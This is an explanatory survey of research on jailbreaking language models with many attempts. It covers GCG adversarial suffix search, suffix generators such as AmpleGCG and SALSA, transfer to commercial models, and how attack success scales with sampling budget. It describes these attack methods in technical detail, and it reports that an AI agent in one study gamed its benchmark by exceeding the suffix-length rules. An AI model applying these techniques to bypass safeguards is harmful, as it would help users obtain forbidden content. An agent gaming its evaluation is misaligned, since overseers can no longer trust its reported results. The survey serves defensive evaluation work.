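# Robustness of language model safety defences against attackers who can make very many attempts

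## Why the number of attempts matters

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, forbid them to help with certain things, such as biological weapons and malicious software. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a forbidden answer. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays written by hand. Others use an adversarial suffix, which is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. Programs can now generate these suffixes in very large numbers. Developers surround their models with several layers of defence, each of which stops most attacks but misses a few. A small failure rate may be tolerable when a user asks once, but a program that asks a thousand times has many more chances to get a forbidden answer.

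### The path of one request

When a user asks a commercial chat model for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for ransom, the provider can act on the user's account before any model reads the request. A rate limit caps how many requests the account may send in a given time. The provider may also treat some accounts more strictly than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a setting for accounts that look risky, under which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity help. Vetted security researchers can apply for looser rules.

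The prompt then goes through a filter, usually a safety classifier, which is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Astra has two classifiers in sequence. A fast one decides only whether the text touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model checks the text against OpenAI's policy. When a classifier judges a request or an answer harmful, that judgement is recorded as a flag, and an account that collects flags may be reviewed.

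Developers choose where to set the threshold. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin", meaning that they also block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks.

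Even a cautious filter misses some high-risk content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor caught 87.7% of high-risk biology examples and 74.9% of high-risk cybersecurity examples when it read only the prompts. When it also read the answers, it caught 94.8% and 80.6%. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these results don't show the miss rate for ordinary traffic, but an attacker's requests also differ from ordinary traffic.

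If the ransomware request gets past the prompt filter, it reaches the model, which tends to refuse such requests because of its training. But a chat model normally picks each word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A suffix works by shifting those probabilities to make an answer more likely.

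The last check is a filter on the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the output to the user until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows why a provider would check answers as well as prompts. In one design it tested, a classifier read each prompt and decided whether the request needed any protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks on that design.

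What is left after all these layers is the per-attempt success probability, p: the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. It is tempting to get p by multiplication. If the prompt filter lets 10% of attacks through and the answer filter lets 10% through, then 1% should pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write out what this leaves aside. For two layers that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that passes both is

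p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Multiplying is right only when ρ is zero. With ρ at 0.5, the two 10% layers let through 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the naive figure. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's own measurements, on open-weight models from 2023, the layers did not fail independently. OpenAI seems alert to the problem, since for biology it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" them.

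### One request, N suffixes

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a bulk attack, the attacker has one harmful request and tries it with each of N suffixes. Only one has to work, so the defender has to stop all N. An attack that tries N independent variants of a request in this way is called a Best-of-N attack, and N is its sampling budget.

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, put the same thing in symbols. Let f be the model, q the request and s₁ to s_N the suffixes, and let ℓ(f, q, sᵢ) equal 1 if the answer to q with suffix sᵢ breaks the safety policy and 0 otherwise. The attack on q succeeds if ℓ equals 1 for at least one i. A judge, which can be a person or a program, determines the value of ℓ by deciding whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests in a set for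 which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take an attack success rate reported without a number of attempts to mean ASR@1.

The number of attempts, N, that an attacker can make depends on their access to the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, distinguishes two kinds of access. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's weights and internal values to compute better prompts, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs.

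Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has white-box access and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, because no provider can impose a rate limit or close their account. The filters on prompts and answers are separate programs that the owner need not run, so the attack only has to overcome the model's trained refusal. The owner could also retrain the model to stop refusing, which would make suffixes unnecessary, but Xu and colleagues leave this route out of their threat model. A private copy is still useful for developing attacks on other models, because attacks can transfer, meaning that they succeed on a model other than the one they were developed on.

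A paying user of a commercial API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, has black-box access and faces every layer of defence. Each attempt costs money and may be flagged, but large totals are still possible. A red team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), generated hundreds of thousands of attempts against three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. They spread these over 7,826 harmful requests, an average of fewer than 130 attempts per request across all three models combined. This is good evidence that outsiders can make many attempts, but weaker evidence about what thousands of attempts on a single request would do.

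Rajput and Subramanyam's suffix generator, a program described in the next section, needs about 0.04 seconds per prompt, so it can produce a thousand suffixes in 40 seconds. Getting the target model to answer a thousand times is much slower and more expensive.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

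1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

| p | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

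If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. This helps the defender much less when attempts take little time or money. A defender who wants to hold an attacker with a thousand attempts to a 1% chance of success would need to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 100,000.

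In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of defence, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This need helps a great deal against an attacker who can make few attempts, but much less against one who can make many. Suppose a project needs ten separate answers and p is 1% for each attempt. By the formula, the chance of obtaining all ten is about 1% with 100 attempts per answer and about 94% with 500. The need for many steps helps least against a universal jailbreak, one attack string or method that works on many different harmful requests, because the attacker only has to find it once and can then reuse it at every step.

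Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the same formula (at p = 1%, the chance of success is roughly 60% after 90 attempts) and warn that it need not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty. Its assumptions of independent attempts and a constant p can both fail. Suffixes that are near-copies of one another tend to fail together, so a hundred of them give a lower chance of success than a hundred independent attempts. Harmful requests also differ in how hard they are to get answered, so using one average p can mislead badly. The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, but stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier requests, can make later attempts harder, and an account ban can end the series early.

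The formula can greatly overestimate an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else. On a system that operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. At that p, the formula predicts a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Prompt injection is not jailbreaking, but these figures show that success can keep rising with more attempts while rising much more slowly than it would if the attempts were identical and independent.

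### Drawing at random and searching

A Best-of-N attacker does not use the replies to failed attempts to choose the next one, so all N variants of a prompt can be sent at once. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) lists as a strength of the method that it works on black-box models, without information about their inner workings. The failures may also contain little to learn from. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), gave language models lists of altered prompts that had worked and lists that had not, and asked them to describe each. The models did not notice a difference, and the alterations that worked bore no significant relation to the content of the request. The 2024 models may have missed a pattern that a more capable reader would find. If there is no pattern, trying another random variant is as good as any other strategy.

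An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence, often using each reply to choose the next attempt. PAIR, which Nguyen and colleagues included in their tests, is a simple case: one language model rewrites the prompt after each reply, and another scores the reply to show whether the rewriting helped. When such a search goes well, p rises from attempt to attempt, so the formula understates the danger because it uses a fixed p. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of safety evaluation, therefore treats near-duplicates, independent samples and adaptive attempts as producing different curves that should not be merged into a single figure for a model.

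How well a search goes depends on what each reply reveals:

- The full answer tells the attacker most in ordinary use. A half-refusal, or a vague answer where the last one was a flat no, shows which way to move.
- A score is better still for a program. It may be the probability the model gave to each word, or a classifier's rating of the prompt, and it can register progress even while every attempt fails.
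- A bare notice that the system blocked the request gives one bit of information. The attacker may not learn which layer did the blocking.

Providers share the more useful signals only with testers they trust. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the safety monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier labels, none of which a real attacker would see. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Skilled testers might have found them with less feedback, so the result does not measure how much the feedback helped.

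### Why most tests made only a few attempts

Suppose a benchmark tests a model once on each of 100 harmful requests, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. The benchmark will record about one success, but an attacker who tries each request 500 times will succeed on about 99 of them. Ulurmak and Kurban nevertheless describe reporting the single-attempt figure as standard practice, and Feng and colleagues say that most safety benchmarks allow one or a few attempts per request.

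Much of the reason is cost, because each attempt needs an answer from the model and a verdict from a judge. A thousand attempts at each of 100 requests means 100,000 of both. Feng and colleagues call direct measurement at large N "often prohibitively expensive". They also say the usual design assumes, without stating it, that attackers have only a limited ability to keep asking. The chance that the judge makes at least one mistake also grows with the number of attempts, just as the attacker's chance of success does. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as jailbreaks will report at least one false success in 100 harmless answers 63% of the time.

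Nguyen and colleagues saw both effects when they gave 50 unaltered harmful requests to a local copy of Llama 2, a 2023 model. With one answer per request, the model got a perfect score, with no successful attacks counted by either a stricter automated judge or a cruder one that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases. With 100 answers per request, the stricter judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. The cruder judge counted at least one for all 50, but some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so the exact figures will not carry over.

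The leading companies have begun to change their testing practice. OpenAI now tests its models against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and plots the results against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model passes at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI runs this test on the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in deployment.

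## How adversarial suffixes are produced in bulk

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had limited success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for adversarial suffixes automatically. The search takes minutes or hours for each request. Later researchers used the suffixes that GCG found to train other programs to write similar ones, which cut the time to seconds and then to a fraction of a second.

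### Searching for one suffix

A search program needs a measurable goal. A particular harmful answer makes a poor goal, since most requests have many possible answers and the model may be more likely to produce a different one. Zou and colleagues instead targeted the first few words of the response. A chat model that begins by agreeing ("Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request) tends to go on to answer the request. GCG therefore looks for a suffix that makes such an opening likely.

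Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. Let q be the request, s the suffix and t₁ to t_H the tokens of the opening. GCG tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −log P(t₁ | q, s) − log P(t₂ | q, s, t₁) − … − log P(t_H | q, s, t₁, …, t_{H−1}),

which is low when the whole opening is likely. The opening includes the restated request for a reason. If the goal were only the word "Sure", a suffix could reach it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

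Even a short suffix allows hundreds of thousands of single-token changes, too many to test one by one. An attacker who has the model's weights can narrow them down by computing the gradient, which estimates how much each change would raise or lower the loss. GCG tests a sample of the promising changes on the model, keeps the best one and repeats from there. An older program, AutoPrompt, worked similarly but picked one position in the suffix in advance and considered changes only there. Considering every position made GCG much more successful. When the goal was to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%.

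The gradient may matter less in GCG than the name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection and compared it with a version that proposed changes at random. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient-guided version about 25%. The random version still used the model's probabilities to decide which changes to keep. If the result holds for jailbreaks, a provider that hides a model's weights but reveals its probabilities may still give attackers most of what they need for the search.

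Zou and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests by searching for one that lowered the total loss over several requests. A suffix developed on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 new ones. When they also summed the loss across models from two open-weight families, Vicuna and Guanaco, the resulting suffixes transferred to commercial models. They tried a handful of suffixes on each of 388 requests, and at least one worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these models answered more than 8% of the requests. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, apparently because the suffix fit the source models too closely.

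Success rates for GCG are hard to compare across papers. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures for Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and says the likely cause is the randomness of the search. When a newer method beats GCG by a wide margin, part of the margin may come from a weak GCG run.

### Why the best-scoring suffix often fails

The original GCG returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) plots the loss of the candidates from one search and marks which of them jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some low-loss suffixes failed, and many with a higher loss worked.

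The loss is a sum over the whole opening, and each term is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier tokens. In the failures that Liao and Sun examined, the later tokens were likely but the first was not. In a real attack the model has to write the first token itself. If it starts with "Sorry", it carries on with the refusal, and the later terms no longer matter.

A suffix with a lower loss can work less well, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a 5% chance and each of the other nine a 99% chance, for a loss of about 3.1. With suffix B, it gives each token a 70% chance, for a loss of about 3.6. GCG would choose A because its loss is lower, but a model that always writes its most likely token would agree with suffix B and probably refuse with suffix A.

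Liao and Sun therefore kept every candidate the search had sampled and tried them all. They did this for 30 requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 6 of the 30 requests (20%). For 23 requests (77%), at least one candidate worked, and these requests averaged about 12,300 working suffixes each. On Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, the average was over 46,000.

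A provider that learns of a working suffix can block that exact string. This looked manageable while GCG returned one suffix per request, but blocking strings one at a time can't keep up with thousands for each request and each model. The 12,300 suffixes are not all separate weaknesses. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that candidates from the same step of the search differ by a single token, so a filter that also caught near-copies could block many at once. But Liao and Sun went on to build a generator whose suffixes did not appear among the 192,000 candidates that the search had produced for each request. A blocklist contains only strings that someone has already found, and an attacker with a generator can make new ones faster than a provider can list them. A defence therefore has to recognise something more general, such as the harmful request itself, which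 GCG leaves in plain words in front of the suffix.

### Training a model to write suffixes

The thousands of working suffixes also made good training data. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests and used automated judges to discard the suffixes that failed. For 318 of the requests, they had suffixes that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They then trained Llama-2-7B, the version without chat training, on pairs of requests and suffixes to produce AmpleGCG, a model that writes suffixes for new requests. The slow search takes place once, before any attack, and afterwards the attacker only needs to run AmpleGCG.

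AmpleGCG generates 200 suffixes for a request in about 4 seconds on a single graphics processor. Running GCG separately on the 100 test requests took 122 hours, or more than an hour per request.

None of the 100 test requests had appeared in training, and Liao and Sun deliberately made the set hard. They took 56 of them from the 127 requests on which the original search had found nothing that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The results on that model were:

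| Suffixes per request | Requests with at least one success | Working suffixes per successful request |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 93% | 6.9 |
| 200 | 99% | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 |

At 200 suffixes per request, only about one in 18 worked, so the attack succeeded by making many different attempts. Liao and Sun had set the target model to write its most likely token every time, so sending the same suffix again would have produced the same answer. The rise from 83% to 100% therefore came from the variety of the suffixes, not from the randomness that commercial chat models normally add. To get that variety, Liao and Sun used a text generation method that penalises suffixes for resembling one another.

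The results on the 56 hard requests show that a very large number of attempts with one method can fail even when the model is vulnerable. The original search tried about 192,000 candidates on each request without success. AmpleGCG succeeded on 54 of the 56 with 100 suffixes per request, and on all of them with 1,000. The older method also did well when Liao and Sun used it to search for universal suffixes and kept 257 of them. For 80% of the hard requests, at least one of those suffixes worked. The original search probably failed because its candidates resembled one another too closely.

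To attack commercial models, Liao and Sun trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes for four Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on 50 requests. Against the newer of two versions of GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 92% of the requests with 200 suffixes each, and on up to 99% with more suffixes or a small addition to the prompt. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 6% with 200 suffixes and 12% (six requests) with 400. Zou and colleagues had reported 47% for GPT-4, but they attacked an earlier version, used different requests and judged the answers differently, so the drop can't all be credited to better safety training. Still, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on none of the requests in Liao and Sun's test, which suggests that the newer version of GPT-4 was harder to attack.

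AmpleGCG-Plus, released later in 2024, kept the basic design and improved the training. Kumar and colleagues found that a model that has already learned ordinary language is a better starting point for generating gibberish than an untrained one. With 100 suffixes per request, a generator built on the pre-trained Llama-2-7B succeeded on 96% of the requests in a validation set, against 74% for one trained from scratch. They also used about 100 times as many training suffixes as Liao and Sun had, and selected them with a stricter judge, because the old one had often accepted answers that did not refuse but contained nothing harmful. The stricter judge removed about 1.6 million training pairs, yet success rose from 96% to 99%.

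AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 12% of requests to GPT-4 with 200 suffixes each, twice AmpleGCG's rate, and on 22% with a small addition to the prompt. On GPT-4o, the gain was slight, from 16% to 18%. Kumar and colleagues counted a success only when two judges agreed, and by that standard the original AmpleGCG's success rate at 100 suffixes falls from 93% to 81%. They published the generator and its training data, so an attacker who uses them doesn't need to run GCG.

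### A smaller and faster generator

SALSA, Rajput and Subramanyam's suffix generator, uses a variational autoencoder instead of a large language model. In this kind of neural network, an encoder turns each training suffix into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the suffix from them. Training also pushes the numbers towards a standard bell curve. Afterwards, the attacker needs only the decoder, which turns random numbers drawn from the bell curve into new suffixes that resemble the training ones.

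AmpleGCG generates suffixes tailored to each request, whereas SALSA generates them without using the request. The fact that SALSA's suffixes work at all suggests that many suffixes exploit a general weakness in how chat models process a prompt. Rajput and Subramanyam cite earlier work by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, who found that suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on. The suffixes that worked on the most requests had the strongest influence on how the model processed the last few tokens before its answer.

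SALSA was trained on only 1,686 suffixes, which GCG had found for small models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. It generates a batch of 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds. In Rajput and Subramanyam's test, AmpleGCG-Plus took 3.46 seconds to generate the same number, and GCG took 367 seconds to find one.

With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA performed about as well as AmpleGCG-Plus against older models. It succeeded on 96% of 100 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-13b-chat, compared with 99% for AmpleGCG-Plus, and on 99% against GPT-3.5, compared with 98%. But against GPT-4o, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 22% for the best version of AmpleGCG-Plus and 1% for a version trained only on suffixes from Llama 2.

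Rajput and Subramanyam credit SALSA's lead to its mixture of training suffixes from three model families. This is plausible, given how much the choice of source models changed the results for AmpleGCG-Plus, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. About three quarters of SALSA's training suffixes came from a single model, and its source models were also newer than those behind AmpleGCG-Plus. Training a separate generator on each family, and another on an even mixture, would help settle the question.

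They also offer a mathematical reason why imitation should preserve an attack's strength. The average success rate of suffixes drawn from the generator can differ from that of suffixes drawn from the training set by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of suffixes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no suffix in common. If the training suffixes work 30% of the time and the distance is 0.1, the generator's suffixes must work between 20% and 40% of the time.

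The bound is correct, but it explains little about SALSA's results. Rajput and Subramanyam do not report the distance, which is probably large. They define the training distribution as the exact list of 1,686 strings, so a suffix not on the list counts fully towards the distance, even if it differs from a listed one by a single token. A generator that wrote only new suffixes would have a distance of 1, and the bound would allow any success rate from 0% to 100%. The generator could make the distance small only by reproducing the list, which would defeat its purpose. The bound also covers only the average success of one suffix on a given model. It does not guarantee success after many attempts, which depends on how varied the suffixes are, or transfer from the source models to a new target.

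Other generators don't need a collection of suffixes. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write text from left to right and can fill in a prompt for a given answer. An attacker can start from the kind of answer they want and sample prompts that might lead to it. The prompts are closer to ordinary text than GCG's gibberish, and the paper reports that they transfer to many black-box models. A provider that prepared only for strange-looking strings would be poorly defended against them.

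### AI agents that improve the search

More than 30 methods derive from GCG, and human researchers designed most of them. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed the methods. The agents had access to the earlier methods and their results, and repeatedly wrote and tested new search programs within a fixed computing budget.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The attack succeeded if a suffix made the classifier label a harmful request as safe. The methods were tested on 40 requests that the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded 48% of the time, while two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that reached 75% and 80%.

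The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents' best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their methods on different models and for a different task, so they had not simply tailored them to this target. However, the attacker only had to make the model output a single fixed word, which is easier than getting a long and useful answer to a harmful request.

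The agents made this progress mostly by combining and tuning known ideas. Opus 4.6 did much worse when it started with GCG alone instead of the full library of earlier methods. Late in one run, after it had run out of real improvements, it began to game the test, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, and those gains did not carry over to new targets. Still, recombining known ideas was enough to beat every existing method in the comparison, so a defence that survives the published attacks may fail against better-tuned versions of them, which no longer take much human labour to produce. *Claudini* argues that developers should have to test new defences against this kind of automated research before claiming they are robust.

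All these attacks require the target's weights. They directly threaten open-weight models, including open-weight classifiers that a company might use as filters. They help against a closed model only if the suffixes transfer to it. Better search programs could also supply better training data for generators like AmpleGCG and SALSA.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models targeted in the generator experiments are old. Llama 2, Vicuna and the original GPT-4 date from 2023, GPT-3.5 is older, and GPT-4o is from 2024. High success rates on these models show that generators can work, but they are weak evidence of how well generators work on current models.

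In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) retested AmpleGCG with 15 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. They also sent each request 15 times without a suffix, which shows how much of the success comes from repetition alone.

| Target | With AmpleGCG suffixes | Plain request repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the suffixes gave no advantage, but an attack that hid the request inside a differently structured task succeeded on 60% of the requests within 36 attempts. Luo and Han ran their main tests on models below the frontier, partly because attacks almost never succeeded against the strongest commercial models in trial runs.

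Single suffixes do even worse on recent commercial models. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) developed GCG suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The suffixes succeeded on at most 0.2% of 520 requests to each model. The team also tested ADV-LLM, another trained suffix generator, using only its most likely suffix. It succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-5 and 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on 11% for Qwen3-235B and 29% for DeepSeek V3.2, both open-weight models.

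Adversarial strings seem to transfer much better to models closely related to the one they were developed on. Hofer and colleagues took prompt injection strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker may therefore do much better against a commercial model if anyone has released the weights of a closely related model.

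These low figures come from few attempts per request. ADV-LLM had one suffix per request and AmpleGCG had 15, while SALSA needed 100 to reach 45% on GPT-4o. A 1% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could mean that every request has a small chance of success. If so, a thousand varied suffixes would probably succeed on nearly all of them. It could also mean that about five of the 520 requests are easy and the rest almost never work, so more suffixes would add little. None of these tests gave a suffix generator hundreds of attempts per request against a commercial model newer than GPT-4o, so they can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

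## How success grows with the number of attempts

Harmful requests differ in difficulty, so success climbs more slowly than 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts, and researchers disagree about how much more slowly. This matters to developers who can test a model with only about a hundred attempts per request but need to know the success rate after 10,000.

### Easy requests and hard requests

Rajput and Subramanyam repeated their test of SALSA, their fast suffix generator, on Llama-2-13b-chat with seven sampling budgets.

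| Suffixes per request (N) | Measured success | 1 − 0.95^N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Rajput and Subramanyam conclude from the steep rise that SALSA has not settled on a few reliable suffixes. If it had, its success rate would be high even with few attempts.

The formula stays fairly close to the measurements up to 35 suffixes and then overestimates the attacker's success. At 100 suffixes it predicts that 0.6% of the requests remain unbroken, but 4% did. Part of the gap could be noise, because the 5% at N = 1 comes from only five broken requests and the true average could lie anywhere between 2% and 11%. But no single value of p fits the whole table. The result at 25 suffixes implies a p of 5.1%, the result at 50 implies 3.6% and the result at 100 implies 3.2%.

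The implied p falls because the easy requests succeed early, so those that remain are harder. Suppose p is 9% for half of the requests and 1% for the other half, which gives an average of 5%, as in SALSA's test. After 100 attempts, almost every request in the easy half has succeeded, but 37% of the hard half have not. The overall success rate is therefore 82%, instead of the 99% expected if p were 5% for every request. Any spread in p has this effect, because the chance of N failures, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average over a mixed set of requests is always higher than its value at the average p. Near-copies among the suffixes would also slow the rise in the success rate.

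The shortfall can be much larger than SALSA's. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a small and very old language model, to write natural-sounding suffixes for 104 requests. Averaged over six target models, success was 33% with one suffix, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. If p had been 33% for every request, ten suffixes would have given 98% success. Averaging over weaker and stronger targets makes p vary more. Beetham and colleagues also prove that the gap between their method and an ideal attacker shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1). They measure this gap with a score for how well a suffix pushes the model towards a harmful answer, so the bound does not give a success rate for any N.

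### Up to 10,000 variants per request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tested many more attempts. Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, up to 10,000 times with different random changes to its letters and capitals, stopping when it succeeded. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

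With the full 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. All these models date from 2024. When sent each request once, unmodified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

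Many of the successes came early. After 100 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, a run of up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Successes came more gradually on the Gemini models, with only 22% to 30% of the eventual jailbreaks occurring in the first 100 attempts.

With 500 attempts, altered prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same prompt sent repeatedly, depending on the model. When the team repeated the full attack with almost no randomness in the targets' answers, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and by about 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On most models, then, varying the prompts contributed more to the attack's success than the randomness of the answers did.

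Hughes and colleagues found that a simple equation described the results on most models:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope, b, was similar for many models, while the constant a varied considerably. A curve of this form through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has a slope of about 0.28 and would reach only 88% at 100,000 attempts. Under the simple formula, a model that complied with 41% of requests after 100 attempts would comply with 99.5% after 1,000.

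The power law also gave usable forecasts. When the team fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted success at 10,000, the average error for text prompts was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, and success against GPT-4o rose faster than a power law predicts.

Hughes and colleagues did not derive the equation from anything more basic, but a side result suggests an explanation. They ranked the requests by how many attempts each took and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. A request that was hard to get past one model was usually hard to get past the others, so differences between requests are large and fairly stable.

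### Deriving a power law

Feng and colleagues model those differences by assuming that each request has its own fixed p, and that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution. This distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β set the shape.

Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request survives N attempts, only changes β into β + N, so the average over all requests has an exact solution:

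1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

The share of unbroken requests therefore falls as a power of N, although each single request follows the ordinary formula. After N attempts, the survivors are mostly requests with a p below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are almost unbreakable, so success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as a sign of fast growth, but their own equation implies the opposite.)

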